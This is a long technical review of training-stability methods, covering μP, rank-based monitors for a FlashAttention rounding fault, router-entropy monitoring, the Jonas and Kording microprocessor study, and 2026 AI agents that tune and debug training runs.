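At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the input, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Standard initialisation corrects for this by making the weights smaller in wider networks. Training then changes the weights in ways that depend on the inputs, so the terms it adds tend to have the same sign, and their sum grows in proportion to $n$. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however small the gradient. If the input entries are about 1, a single step can therefore change each output entry by up to about

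$$\Delta y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta W_{ij}\,x_j\approx \eta\, n$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 but 8.2 at width 8,192, far more than the typical output of about 1.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem. A token's first vector, its embedding, is looked up in a table rather than computed as a sum over $n$ terms, so each step changes it by about the same amount at any width. A rate low enough for the large matrices in a wide network would leave the embeddings almost untrained.

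Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each kind of weight its own rule. It follows from three requirements: the entries of every activation vector should stay about the same size at any width, the output should not grow with width, and all the weights should learn as fast as they can without divergence. For a transformer trained with Adam, the rules are:

| Quantity | Usual rule | μP | Change under μP when all widths grow 16-fold |
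|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of embeddings | Constant | Constant | None |
| Learning rate of hidden matrices | Constant | Proportional to $1/n$ | Divided by 16 |
| Learning rate of output matrix | Constant | Proportional to $1/n$ | Divided by 16 |
| Typical initial weight in output matrix | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Proportional to $1/n$ | Divided by 16 |
| Divisor of attention logits | $\sqrt{d_k}$ | $d_k$ | Multiplied by 16 |

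The last row corrects the original transformer's calculation, which assumed that queries and keys are independent. Training makes them correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$.

This correction doesn't prevent every attention failure. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, models trained with a version of μP still needed QK normalisation. The theory covers a fixed number of training steps as width increases, but query and key weights can keep growing as training continues.

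### Checking the sizes against the theory

The rules are easy to get wrong in code, so *Tensor Programs V* proposes a test called the coordinate check. An engineer builds the same model at several widths, trains each version for a few steps and records the average absolute value of the entries in every activation vector. Each average should stay roughly constant as width increases. If one grows or falls towards zero, the code has a bug. A transformer with the usual rules fails the check after one training step because its output logits and attention logits grow with width, although its embeddings do not.

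The instructions for the accompanying software, Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) and Hyperparameter Transfer (μTransfer)*, recommend a higher learning rate for the check than for real training, because the initial values can hide slow growth. They also list two exceptions, the network's output and its attention logits, which may start out smaller in wider models but should show roughly flat lines after a few steps.

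An engineer can interpret these plots without having seen a run fail, whereas Wortsman's team needed failed runs to set its danger level for attention logits. But the coordinate check mainly tests whether the code follows the theory. It can't establish that the theory's three requirements are the right ones; the evidence for that is whether settings copied from small models work in larger ones.

Interpreting the results also takes some judgement. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), which proposes a new way of updating weights, ran the check at five widths from 128 to 2,048, with 20 training steps and five random seeds. The activations had the same typical size at every width. They changed less in wider models, although the difference shrank with each doubling. The paper counts this as a pass, and Microsoft also accepts curves that level off at large widths. The conclusion depends on the trend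 continuing, since the largest models are several times wider than those tested.

New architectures also need new derivations of the μP rules. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) had to trace the sizes of vectors through the gates of a newer architecture before it could state the rules for it. According to EleutherAI, a research group that published a guide to μP with the chip company Cerebras, μP has seen limited use because its mathematics is complicated and it is difficult to implement.

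### Copying settings from small models to large ones

To test the method on language models, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version of BERT with 13 million parameters and used the best for both standard sizes of BERT. The whole search cost about as much computation as training BERT-large once. For GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they reduced the width from 4,096 to 256, which left a model with about 40 million parameters. That search cost 7% as much as training the full model. The losses on held-out text were:

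| Large model | Small model | Original settings | Copied without μP | Copied with μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million | 13 million | 1.995 | Diverged | 1.970 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | 1.731 | Diverged | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 2.03 | Not reported | 1.98 |

The BERT results are more convincing than the GPT-3 results. The GPT-3 model with μP kept diverging because of numerical problems, so the team trained it in 32-bit precision, while the comparison model used 16-bit. The two models also represented token positions differently, by mistake. Either difference could account for some of the improvement.

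A smaller experiment gave both methods the same amount of computation. The researchers searched for settings either on a translation model with 40 million parameters or on a copy a quarter as wide, and repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the narrow copy and 35.00 with the full model. Searching on the narrow copy was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 compared with 33.62 for the full model, because the same computation allowed 64 attempts instead of five.

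Settings that mainly stop a model from memorising its training data, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) points out that μP comes from an analysis of networks near their starting weights, and proposes a separate rule for weight decay. Copying settings to deeper models, as the BERT experiment did, worked in practice but had no theoretical justification in 2022.

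The method works only if the small model is wide enough to share the large model's best learning rate. But if the small model were also wide enough to learn the same function, nobody would need to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* describes the best settings as a "coarse" variable that converges at modest widths, much faster than the function the network computes, but does not explain why.

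μP is a good example of the "learning mechanics" that Simon and colleagues want, since it predicts the size of activations throughout a network without reference to what the network has learned.

### Tracing a rounding fault to the weight updates

μP predicts how a healthy network should behave. Huang and colleagues start from a known fault and work out which measurement would reveal it earliest. They look for the part of the network's state where the fault leaves a lasting trace, derive what the trace should look like, and monitor a quantity that shows it clearly.

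Their main example is a fault in FlashAttention. To adjust the queries and keys, the program multiplies each token's attention output $O$ by the corresponding gradient $dO$, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get one number per token. Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao found in 2025 that low-precision arithmetic can push this number in a consistent direction. An error $e_j$ in the number for token $j$ adds the following matrix to the update of the query weights, apart from a constant factor:

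$$e_jR_j,\qquad R_j=X_j^{\top}(PK)_j$$

Here $X_j$ is the token's vector, $P$ is the table of attention shares, and $(PK)_j$ is the average of the keys weighted by the token's attention shares. A matrix built from two vectors in this way has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row.

One such error does little harm. Over $N$ tokens, the errors add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_jR_j = N M + \text{a random part of order } \sqrt{N}$$

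where $M$ is the average error matrix. If the errors were equally likely to push in either direction, $M$ would be close to zero. If they are biased, and the matrices $R_j$ resemble one another, the errors build up in the same few directions.

If the consistent part of each error is a tenth the size of the random part, the two accumulated parts are about equal after 100 tokens, and the consistent part is ten times larger after 10,000. The derivation assumes that the random parts are independent and that $M$ has low rank, and it predicts that the accumulated updates will look increasingly low-rank too.

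To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues monitored the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the updates, which give how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. One way to summarise them is the effective rank:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it is more sensitive than the effective rank to one dominant direction.

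The choice of matrix matters a great deal. The weights still consist mostly of their random starting values, so a recent fault barely changes the weights' singular values. Subtracting the weights from 500 steps earlier removes those starting values.

The researchers also monitored the change in $W_QW_K^{\top}$, because a head's logits depend on its query and key weights only through this product. A program can compute the product's singular values from a much smaller matrix, which took 0.12 seconds instead of 3.6 in their largest timing test. This method uses only the weights, so engineers can leave FlashAttention unchanged, whereas they would have to modify it to monitor the maximum logit.

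They trained a mixture-of-experts model similar to Qwen3, with 28 layers and 8 billion parameters, of which it used 1 billion for each token. They then deliberately made the arithmetic less precise by cutting off fraction bits of $O$ and $dO$ in the backward pass. The three faulty runs kept zero, one and two fraction bits. With zero fraction bits, a number keeps only its sign and its power of two, so 1.9 becomes 1 and 3.9 becomes 2.

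By step 15,000, the updates in the worst run clearly differed from those in a healthy run with the same settings:

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Faulty run compared with healthy run |
|---|---|
| Effective rank of the weights | 97% |
| Stable rank of the weights | 96% |
| Size of the updates | 104% |
| Effective rank of the updates | 87% |
| Stable rank of the updates | 51% |

At that point the usual metrics gave no reason to stop the faulty run. Its loss and gradient norm were still falling, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, was still improving. The loss started to rise about 4,000 steps later, near step 19,000.

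The advantage of monitoring the product was larger in the milder runs. With one fraction bit, the loss began to rise near step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective rank of the query and key updates was 16.6% lower than in the healthy run, while that of a close approximation to the change in the product was 25.8% lower. With two bits, the differences were 3.5% and 9.9%, but the researchers report no rise in loss for that run, so the 9.9% difference could have been an early warning or a change the model would have tolerated indefinitely.

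The fault is real, but Huang and colleagues tested an artificial version of it, a truncation they call a controlled stress test. A weaker error in an ordinary run might be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The monitor also needs a baseline, because healthy updates can have low rank too. Engineers training a very large model seldom have an identical healthy run to compare it with. They could instead watch for a reversal in the run's own effective rank, since the healthy run's rose and then levelled off, but the experiment doesn't establish how often that rule would raise a false alarm.

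### How a router statistic can mislead

Huang and colleagues also examine a statistic that some engineering teams already monitor in mixture-of-experts models, the similarity between the router's weight vectors. The router has one weight vector $w_i$ for each expert. It scores each expert for a token $x$ by the dot product $w_i\cdot x$, applies softmax to the scores and sends the token to the highest-scoring experts. The teams assume that experts with similar vectors are becoming redundant.

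Adding the same vector $a$ to every expert's weights shows what is wrong with this:

$$(w_i+a)\cdot x = w_i\cdot x + a\cdot x$$

Adding the same vector to every expert's weights changes all of a token's scores by the same amount. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, so each token still goes to the same experts in the same proportions, but the cosine similarity between the experts' weights can change a lot. For example, two experts with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose similarity is 0.96. For the token (2, 1), the scores rise from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10, and the split stays at 73% to 27%.

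Finished models show that this is more than a mathematical curiosity. The researchers compared the similarity with routing entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its probabilities over the experts for each token:

| Model | Average similarity of router weights | Routing entropy, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.51 | 94.4% |
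| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.16 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (preview) | 0.18 | 49.3% |

The first two models spread their probabilities equally widely, even though their similarities are very different. The last two have almost the same similarity but route very differently.

Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring the entropy instead, because it is computed from the probabilities the router uses. It can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the load on each expert. If the router assigns nearly all of each token's probability to one expert, but favours different experts for different tokens, the loads can be perfectly balanced while the entropy is close to zero.

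In the experiments, higher learning rates made the entropy fall earlier and further when the loss had no term encouraging balanced routing. When the loss included such a term, several runs recovered after about 1,000 steps, but the run with the highest learning rate, 0.05, did not.

Entropy also has a weakness, because its value in healthy models ranges from about half the maximum to nearly the maximum. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, entropy falls sharply in the deeper layers, and the researchers can't tell whether this is a stable feature of the design or a side effect of training. A sustained fall during a training run is therefore more informative than a low value.

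The two monitors help locate a fault. At step 15,000 of the worst FlashAttention run, routing entropy was within 0.6% of its healthy value, so an engineer would have had reason to look at attention first.

### Other early warnings from 2026

In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk of instability even earlier, before training starts. They run data once through an untrained model and fit a matrix that approximates what each layer does to its input. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. The risk score is the fraction of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05. Layers with many such eigenvalues do little to damp disturbances, so training can diverge at a high learning rate.

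The diverging run had the higher score in 99.5% of pairs in which one run diverged and the other did not. The team also added a penalty to the loss that steers the eigenvalues during training. This reduced the share of diverging runs from 66.7% to 12.5% in models with no normalisation layers and a high learning rate.

The ranking is impressive, but the tests included models with different kinds of normalisation, so some of the score's success may come from picking out designs already known to be fragile. The score also cannot depend on the learning rate, because it is computed before training starts. For the same reason, it could not have detected the FlashAttention fault, which occurs in the backward pass.

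Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, combined many measurements. They deliberately disturbed training runs, for instance by suddenly raising the learning rate, and trained a model to summarise performance, gradients and the optimiser's state in a few numbers. In runs that collapsed, these numbers moved away from their normal range before the collapse, even when no single measurement gave a reliable warning. The researchers identified this pattern after the runs had ended and call it descriptive, not predictive. To use it as a warning, an engineer would still need to know how often healthy runs drift in the same way.

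Reinforcement learning has a warning sign that appears without anyone injecting a fault. In one common form, a language model writes answers to problems that a program can check, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Developers usually write the answers with one program and train the model with another. Both use the same weights, but small differences in their arithmetic lead to slightly different probabilities. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, compare the two for every token:

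$$\rho=\frac{\text{probability in the training program}}{\text{probability in the answering program}}$$

If one program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.48, $\rho$ is about 1.04. The mismatch at a training step is the standard deviation of $\rho$ over all tokens, which would be zero if the programs agreed exactly.

Engineers already knew that this mismatch can grow during training, often alongside instability. The growth was puzzling because the programs synchronise their weights at every step. Dong and colleagues propose that the mismatch distorts how much each token counts in training, so the model is partly trained towards an unintended goal. That can move the weights to a region where the mismatch is even larger.

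They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model learning to solve maths problems. Correcting the token weights, without changing either program's arithmetic, markedly slowed the growth of the mismatch and improved the model's scores on held-out problems. This supports the explanation, but the mismatch still grew, so the correction did not remove every cause.

Another cause may be token-level clipping, a standard safeguard that ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the model wrote the answer. The mismatch grew faster in settings that clipped more tokens, and a method that clips whole answers did not show the same abnormal growth. An engineer who tightened token-level clipping in response to a rising mismatch, hoping to stabilise training, might therefore make the problem worse.

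## What statistics revealed about a chip whose workings were already known

Engineers can tell whether a reading from the coordinate check or the FlashAttention monitor is healthy because they have a prediction to compare it with. Nobody has a known answer to check against for what a large trained network computes, and neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a computer chip, which engineers understand completely, as if it were a brain. Standard neuroscience analyses found plenty of structure in the chip's activity but did not reveal how it processes information.

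### The chip and the standard of success

The chip was the 1975 MOS 6502, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors (tiny electronic switches) connect. From this wiring diagram they built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment.

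Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and did not reconstruct the hardware that handles the joystick.

Any student of computer engineering can explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on the arithmetic unit, which adds the contents of two registers that hold eight bits each. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the analyses would lead towards this description.

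They also discussed an easier standard, which they attribute to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik: someone understands a system if they can fix a broken one. Jonas and Kording (2016), in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, the preprint of the study, added that on this view the ability to fix something is sufficient for understanding. The published version omits that sentence. Read literally, it would credit the Google engineers who stopped their vision transformer from diverging with understanding it. But both versions go on to describe something much harder, which is knowing a part's inputs, transformation and outputs so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. Nobody needs to know that about an attention head to cap its logits. (Kording later returned to what understanding a neural network means, in work with Timothy Lillicrap.)

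### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can't do once the area is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the same with every transistor. They forced it to stay switched on, started each game and checked whether the chip got as far as drawing the first frame:

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
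| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are specialised for Donkey Kong, as a neuroscientist might. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction before its first frame. A transistor needed for that instruction would seem specific to Donkey Kong until someone tested a fourth game that did the same.

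The type of damage matters too. A transistor that is stuck on can disturb the circuits around it, so a failed game doesn't prove that the chip needed that transistor's normal output. The type of alteration also matters in research on attention sinks, where Fesser and colleagues got very different results from two ways of altering a suspected no-op sink.

Even a complete set of single lesions can miss parts that matter. If either of two parts can do a job, removing one at a time makes both look useless. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, a 2022 follow-up, points out that local damage can also affect parts throughout a network, including those not directly connected to the damaged one. It disputes the common assumption that enough single lesions will solve these problems.

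### What the recordings showed

For the other analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip intact and recorded its activity. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a nerve cell.

A tuning curve shows how a cell's firing rate varies with a property of the outside world. The researchers plotted each transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, with curves like those of cells in the visual system. The researchers knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip did different things at different stages of the game, and the screen happened to change too.

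They then looked for coordination among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But the number switching on together varied far more than independence would allow. Weak correlations can have this effect because there are so many pairs. If $n$ transistors each have variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their total is

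$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\right)=n\,v\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

If 64 transistors have a correlation of only 0.05 between each pair, the variance of their total is about four times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in nerve cells, and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The chip shows this pattern even though its transistors interact in simple ways, and the pattern gives no clue to what those interactions accomplish.

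Averages over whole regions of the chip are the closest counterpart to the norms that engineers track in a neural network. Jonas and Kording smoothed the switching activity in each region to imitate the signals that electrodes and brain scanners pick up. The results looked much like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the way that neuroscientists often take as a sign that a brain is near a critical point. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

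The researchers also tested the same regional signals for Granger causality, which holds when the past of signal $X$ improves predictions of signal $Y$ beyond those made from $Y$'s past alone. The results were closer to the truth, correctly showing that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But they also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they did not show the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't already know how the chip worked could not have told which results were wrong.

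Finally, Jonas and Kording used all 3,510 transistors at once. They approximated the activity $A_{it}$ of transistor $i$ at time $t$ as a sum of six shared signals:

$$A_{it}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{6}W_{ik}H_{kt},\qquad W_{ik},\,H_{kt}\ge 0$$

Here $H_{kt}$ is the strength of signal $k$ at time $t$, and $W_{ik}$ is how much of it transistor $i$ carries. (These $W$'s are not a neural network's weights.) The researchers chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the switch between reading and writing memory.

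These are real features of the chip, and this is probably the most successful of the analyses, but it doesn't reveal that the chip follows instructions or what any instruction does. The researchers could name the signals only because they had the list of 25. With an unfamiliar system, they would have found a strong regular pulse and had to guess its purpose.

The wiring diagram was no more revealing. In the part of the chip containing three registers, an algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several "types", including some that store data and others that mostly invert a signal. But all the transistors are physically the same type, and the groups reflect a mixture of circuit design and layout. The simulator still needed the diagram, which made it possible to reproduce everything the chip does without knowing that it contains an adder.

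### The authors' conclusion and their critics

Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone would not produce understanding, since they had unlimited data and still fell well short. They argued that neuroscientists' current methods would not be enough to understand a chip, but did not claim that no method could be. They recommended experiments that isolate one computation at a time, better theories, and analyses that look for hierarchy. If they had known that processors contain adders, for example, they could have searched for one.

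Neuroscientists were divided over the paper. The 2016 Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that some of the audience at a workshop loved the idea and others accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, while evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Brains have backup circuits, vary in their responses and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip can run any program, whereas in a brain, Sejnowski said, the software is the hardware. He concluded that we shouldn't expect methods for understanding one to work on the other.

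Jonas and Kording had conceded most of these differences in the paper and warned against generalising too readily from chips to brains. But they pointed out that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is small and deterministic, and it has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. This is a good reply to the points about randomness and complexity, but a weaker one to the point about software, because a method that links parts to behaviours may do badly on a machine whose parts serve every behaviour.

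SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post, develops that last objection, arguing that games belong to the software, so breaking transistors and watching the games confuses hardware with software. A fairer test would look for damage to the chip's basic abilities, such as adding, comparing and storing numbers. The blogger also notes that damage to a particular brain region often removes a particular function. Jonas and Kording accept that larger lesions, such as disabling the console's whole graphics chip, might separate functions, but they regard knowing where a function happens as only the beginning of understanding it.

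In a public *PLOS Science Wednesday* question-and-answer session, Jonas and Kording (2017) recalled being told by critics that their paper merely proved they were bad at experiments. The criticism has some merit, because starting up three games is a poor way to find an adder. Jonas and Kording and their critics agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. The researchers avoided custom programs partly because neuroscientists can't make a brain run one. This restriction was realistic for neuroscience, but it means the study can't show how well the same analyses would do with better experiments.

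Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* outlines one such approach: work out what each module does, then use the wiring diagram to assemble the modules into a hierarchy. This might satisfy an electrical engineer, but it requires knowing what the modules are, and nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules like this.

### What carries over to trained networks

Researchers can inspect a trained network as fully as the simulated chip, and can give it any input they like. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on such networks for this reason, and because they resemble brains more than a chip does. But researchers usually have no correct description of a network trained on a complex task to check the results against.

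The objection about software is also weaker for neural networks, because removing an attention head is more like deleting part of a program than like breaking a transistor in the processor that runs it. A commenter on the SelfAwarePatterns post similarly argued that if a computer were simulating a network that recognises cats, one broken transistor in the computer could affect every unit in the network. Lesions in neural networks may therefore be easier to interpret than lesions in the 6502, particularly when researchers can predict the effect beforehand, as Fesser and colleagues could with their two kinds of sink.

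*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the study to large AI models and argues that the difficulty grows with scale. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 50 million for every transistor in the 6502. Size alone is a weak argument, because the analyses failed on the chip for reasons that had little to do with its size. The paper's stronger point is that the analyses lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Engineers know the formula for attention because people wrote it, but knowing it is closer to knowing how a transistor works than to knowing what the program does.

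The study does justify caution about inferring a function from a pattern. The chip's rhythms and tuned transistors were real and repeatable, but they would have misled anyone who took them as an explanation of how it computed. A large activation or a stripe on an attention map can mislead in the same way.

But Jonas and Kording did not study whether statistics are enough to keep a system running, which is what engineers need during training. Some of their results might have helped with that, such as the signal that tracked the clock. It would presumably go flat if the clock stopped, so a technician could use it as an alarm without knowing what an instruction is. Nobody tested this, and the study isn't evidence against using statistics to rescue training runs. Successful rescues also don't show that such statistics would have revealed how the chip works.

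Rescuing a training run may also take less knowledge than repairing a chip. After QK-Clip blurs a head's attention, later updates can make up for what the head lost. The 6502 has no such process, so if one of its 1,560 essential transistors sticks, none of the games will start until someone finds and replaces that transistor or replaces the whole chip.

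## AI agents that tune and watch training runs

People did nearly all the monitoring and repair described so far, either by hand or by writing rules that automated it, as with QK-Clip. In 2026, AI agents took over some of this work. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results for hours without further instructions. In the published cases, agents tuned training code, traced crashes and watched training runs. They mostly judged their changes by the loss, the running time or a test score.

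### Autoresearch

One of the best-documented examples is autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps or discards the change depending on whether the result improved, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). The human researcher edits only the agent's instructions.

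The agent tries to lower the loss on held-out text, measured in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss over all tokens}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes of text}}$$

The usual loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text a token covers. Converting it to bits per byte makes models with different vocabularies comparable. If the loss is 2.8 nats per token and a token averages four bytes, the result is about 1.01 bits per byte. VentureBeat reported that 126 experiments in one overnight run lowered this measure from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or by 2.8%.

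Karpathy then left an agent to work for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his own language-model project. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model and timed how long it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists 1.80 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, 11% less than the previous 2.02. The new run used about 8% fewer tokens per parameter, so most of the reduction came from learning more from each token and the rest from faster processing.

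When an agent tries hundreds of changes, some useless ones can look like improvements by chance. If each useless change had a 5% chance of doing so, 700 of them would produce about 35 false successes. The test scores are also noisy. Karpathy had trained the previous record-holder seven times with identical settings, and its scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven runs missed the GPT-2 mark of 0.2565.

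Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for the seven earlier runs. That difference is more than twice the typical variation between single runs, and it appeared in a model twice as deep as the one the agent had tuned, so at least some of the changes must be real improvements.

The gain was moderate by the project's standards. A few days earlier, the time had fallen 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because Karpathy switched to a better training dataset that a contributor had found. Apidog, a software company, reports that further changes from autoresearch later cut the time to 1.65 hours.

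### The missing multiplier

One of the agent's changes was to attention scale. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post paraphrasing Karpathy's announcement, explains that nanochat normalised its queries and keys but didn't multiply the result by anything, so attention was too diffuse.

The limit that QK normalisation puts on logits can stop a head from concentrating on one token in a long text. Suppose that a text has 2,048 tokens, nanochat's default length, and that one token's logit is 6 higher than all the others. Its share of the attention is

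$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+2047}\approx 16\%$$

Multiplying the logits by 1.5 raises the gap to 9 and the share to 80%.

gu-log doesn't give the size of the agent's multiplier or say whether training could change it. If training can, the multiplier might grow out of control, as the learned scales did in NVIDIA's table models, and a five-minute experiment on a small model would probably not reveal it.

The agent's other findings were also routine engineering. It found that one group of weights had no regularisation, that the attention windows were too narrow, and that the optimiser's settings and the initial weights needed adjusting. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not novel research.

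An engineer could have found the missing multiplier by measuring attention entropy, which would have been high, but the agent found it without doing so. programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, gives examples of what the training script prints after each run: the held-out loss, the training time, the peak memory use and how fully the run used the processor. None of these measures the network's internals. An agent that can edit the code could add internal measurements, but the rule for keeping a change uses only the loss, so autoresearch is black-box tuning. Karpathy works in much the same way. In *nanochat* (2025), he lists the plots he likes to check after a change, which cover loss, test scores, memory and speed.

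Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for good settings and network designs that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. He has a point about how the agent chooses what to try. An agent that has read about QK normalisation can guess that a multiplier might help, whereas AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. But both judge a change by whether the score improves.

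Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model, so nothing it found made the agent itself any better.

### A contest to train in fewer steps

The company Prime Intellect gave two agents a similar task. They had to bring a small language model to a fixed loss on held-out text in as few training steps as possible, and could change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial weights and some settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of GPU time. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human entry. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at searching through optimisers, testing ranges of settings and combining methods.

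Newer models have done better. In a later trial of 18 models, summarised in Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 2,726 steps. The contest's latest claimed record was 2,600 steps, which was still awaiting acceptance when Prime Intellect described it.

The winning changes in the later trial included caps and floors on the size of weights and updates. To apply a cap, the training program has to measure those sizes at every step, much as QK-Clip measures the largest logit. So agents can write rules that act on a network's internal statistics. But the contest scores only the number of steps to reach the target loss, and an agent can find a useful cap by trying several and keeping the best, without examining how the weights grow.

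### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own training run

Autoresearch and the contest both involve agents tuning small, separate models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), by contrast, called the new model the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself" and said that the team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

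OpenAI says its researchers used Codex to "monitor and debug the training run for this release". Codex helped them track patterns during training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the model's behaviour differed from earlier models'.

OpenAI does not say which signals Codex read. It might have used the loss, error logs, gradient norms or all of these, so it could have been doing black-box tuning or statistical monitoring. OpenAI also does not say how many faults Codex found, or whether engineers would have missed them.

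The announcement's more detailed examples involve software and behaviour. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did in each turn, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification and how often users reacted well or badly. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report. Engineers also used Codex to find bugs in the program around the model. The announcement doesn't describe Codex examining what the weights compute.

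The phrase "creating itself" can also be misleading. People directed the work and used the model as a tool. The early versions that did the debugging had different weights from the finished model, so they were helping to produce a successor. OpenAI doesn't say whether they came from the same training run.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Both companies have since published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combined public benchmarks with internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in September, and Fortune (2026) called it an unusually granular picture of how far automation has gone inside a leading AI company. Each company measured itself. The main figures count very different things:

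| Company | Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, up from about 3-fold in May 2025 | How much faster Claude makes a small model's training code run | Depends on how slow the original code was |
| Anthropic | Over 80% of code in May 2026 | Share of merged lines that Claude wrote | A line may be trivial or important |
| Anthropic | 8 times as much code as in 2024 | Lines merged per engineer per day | Almost certainly overstates productivity, by Anthropic's own account |
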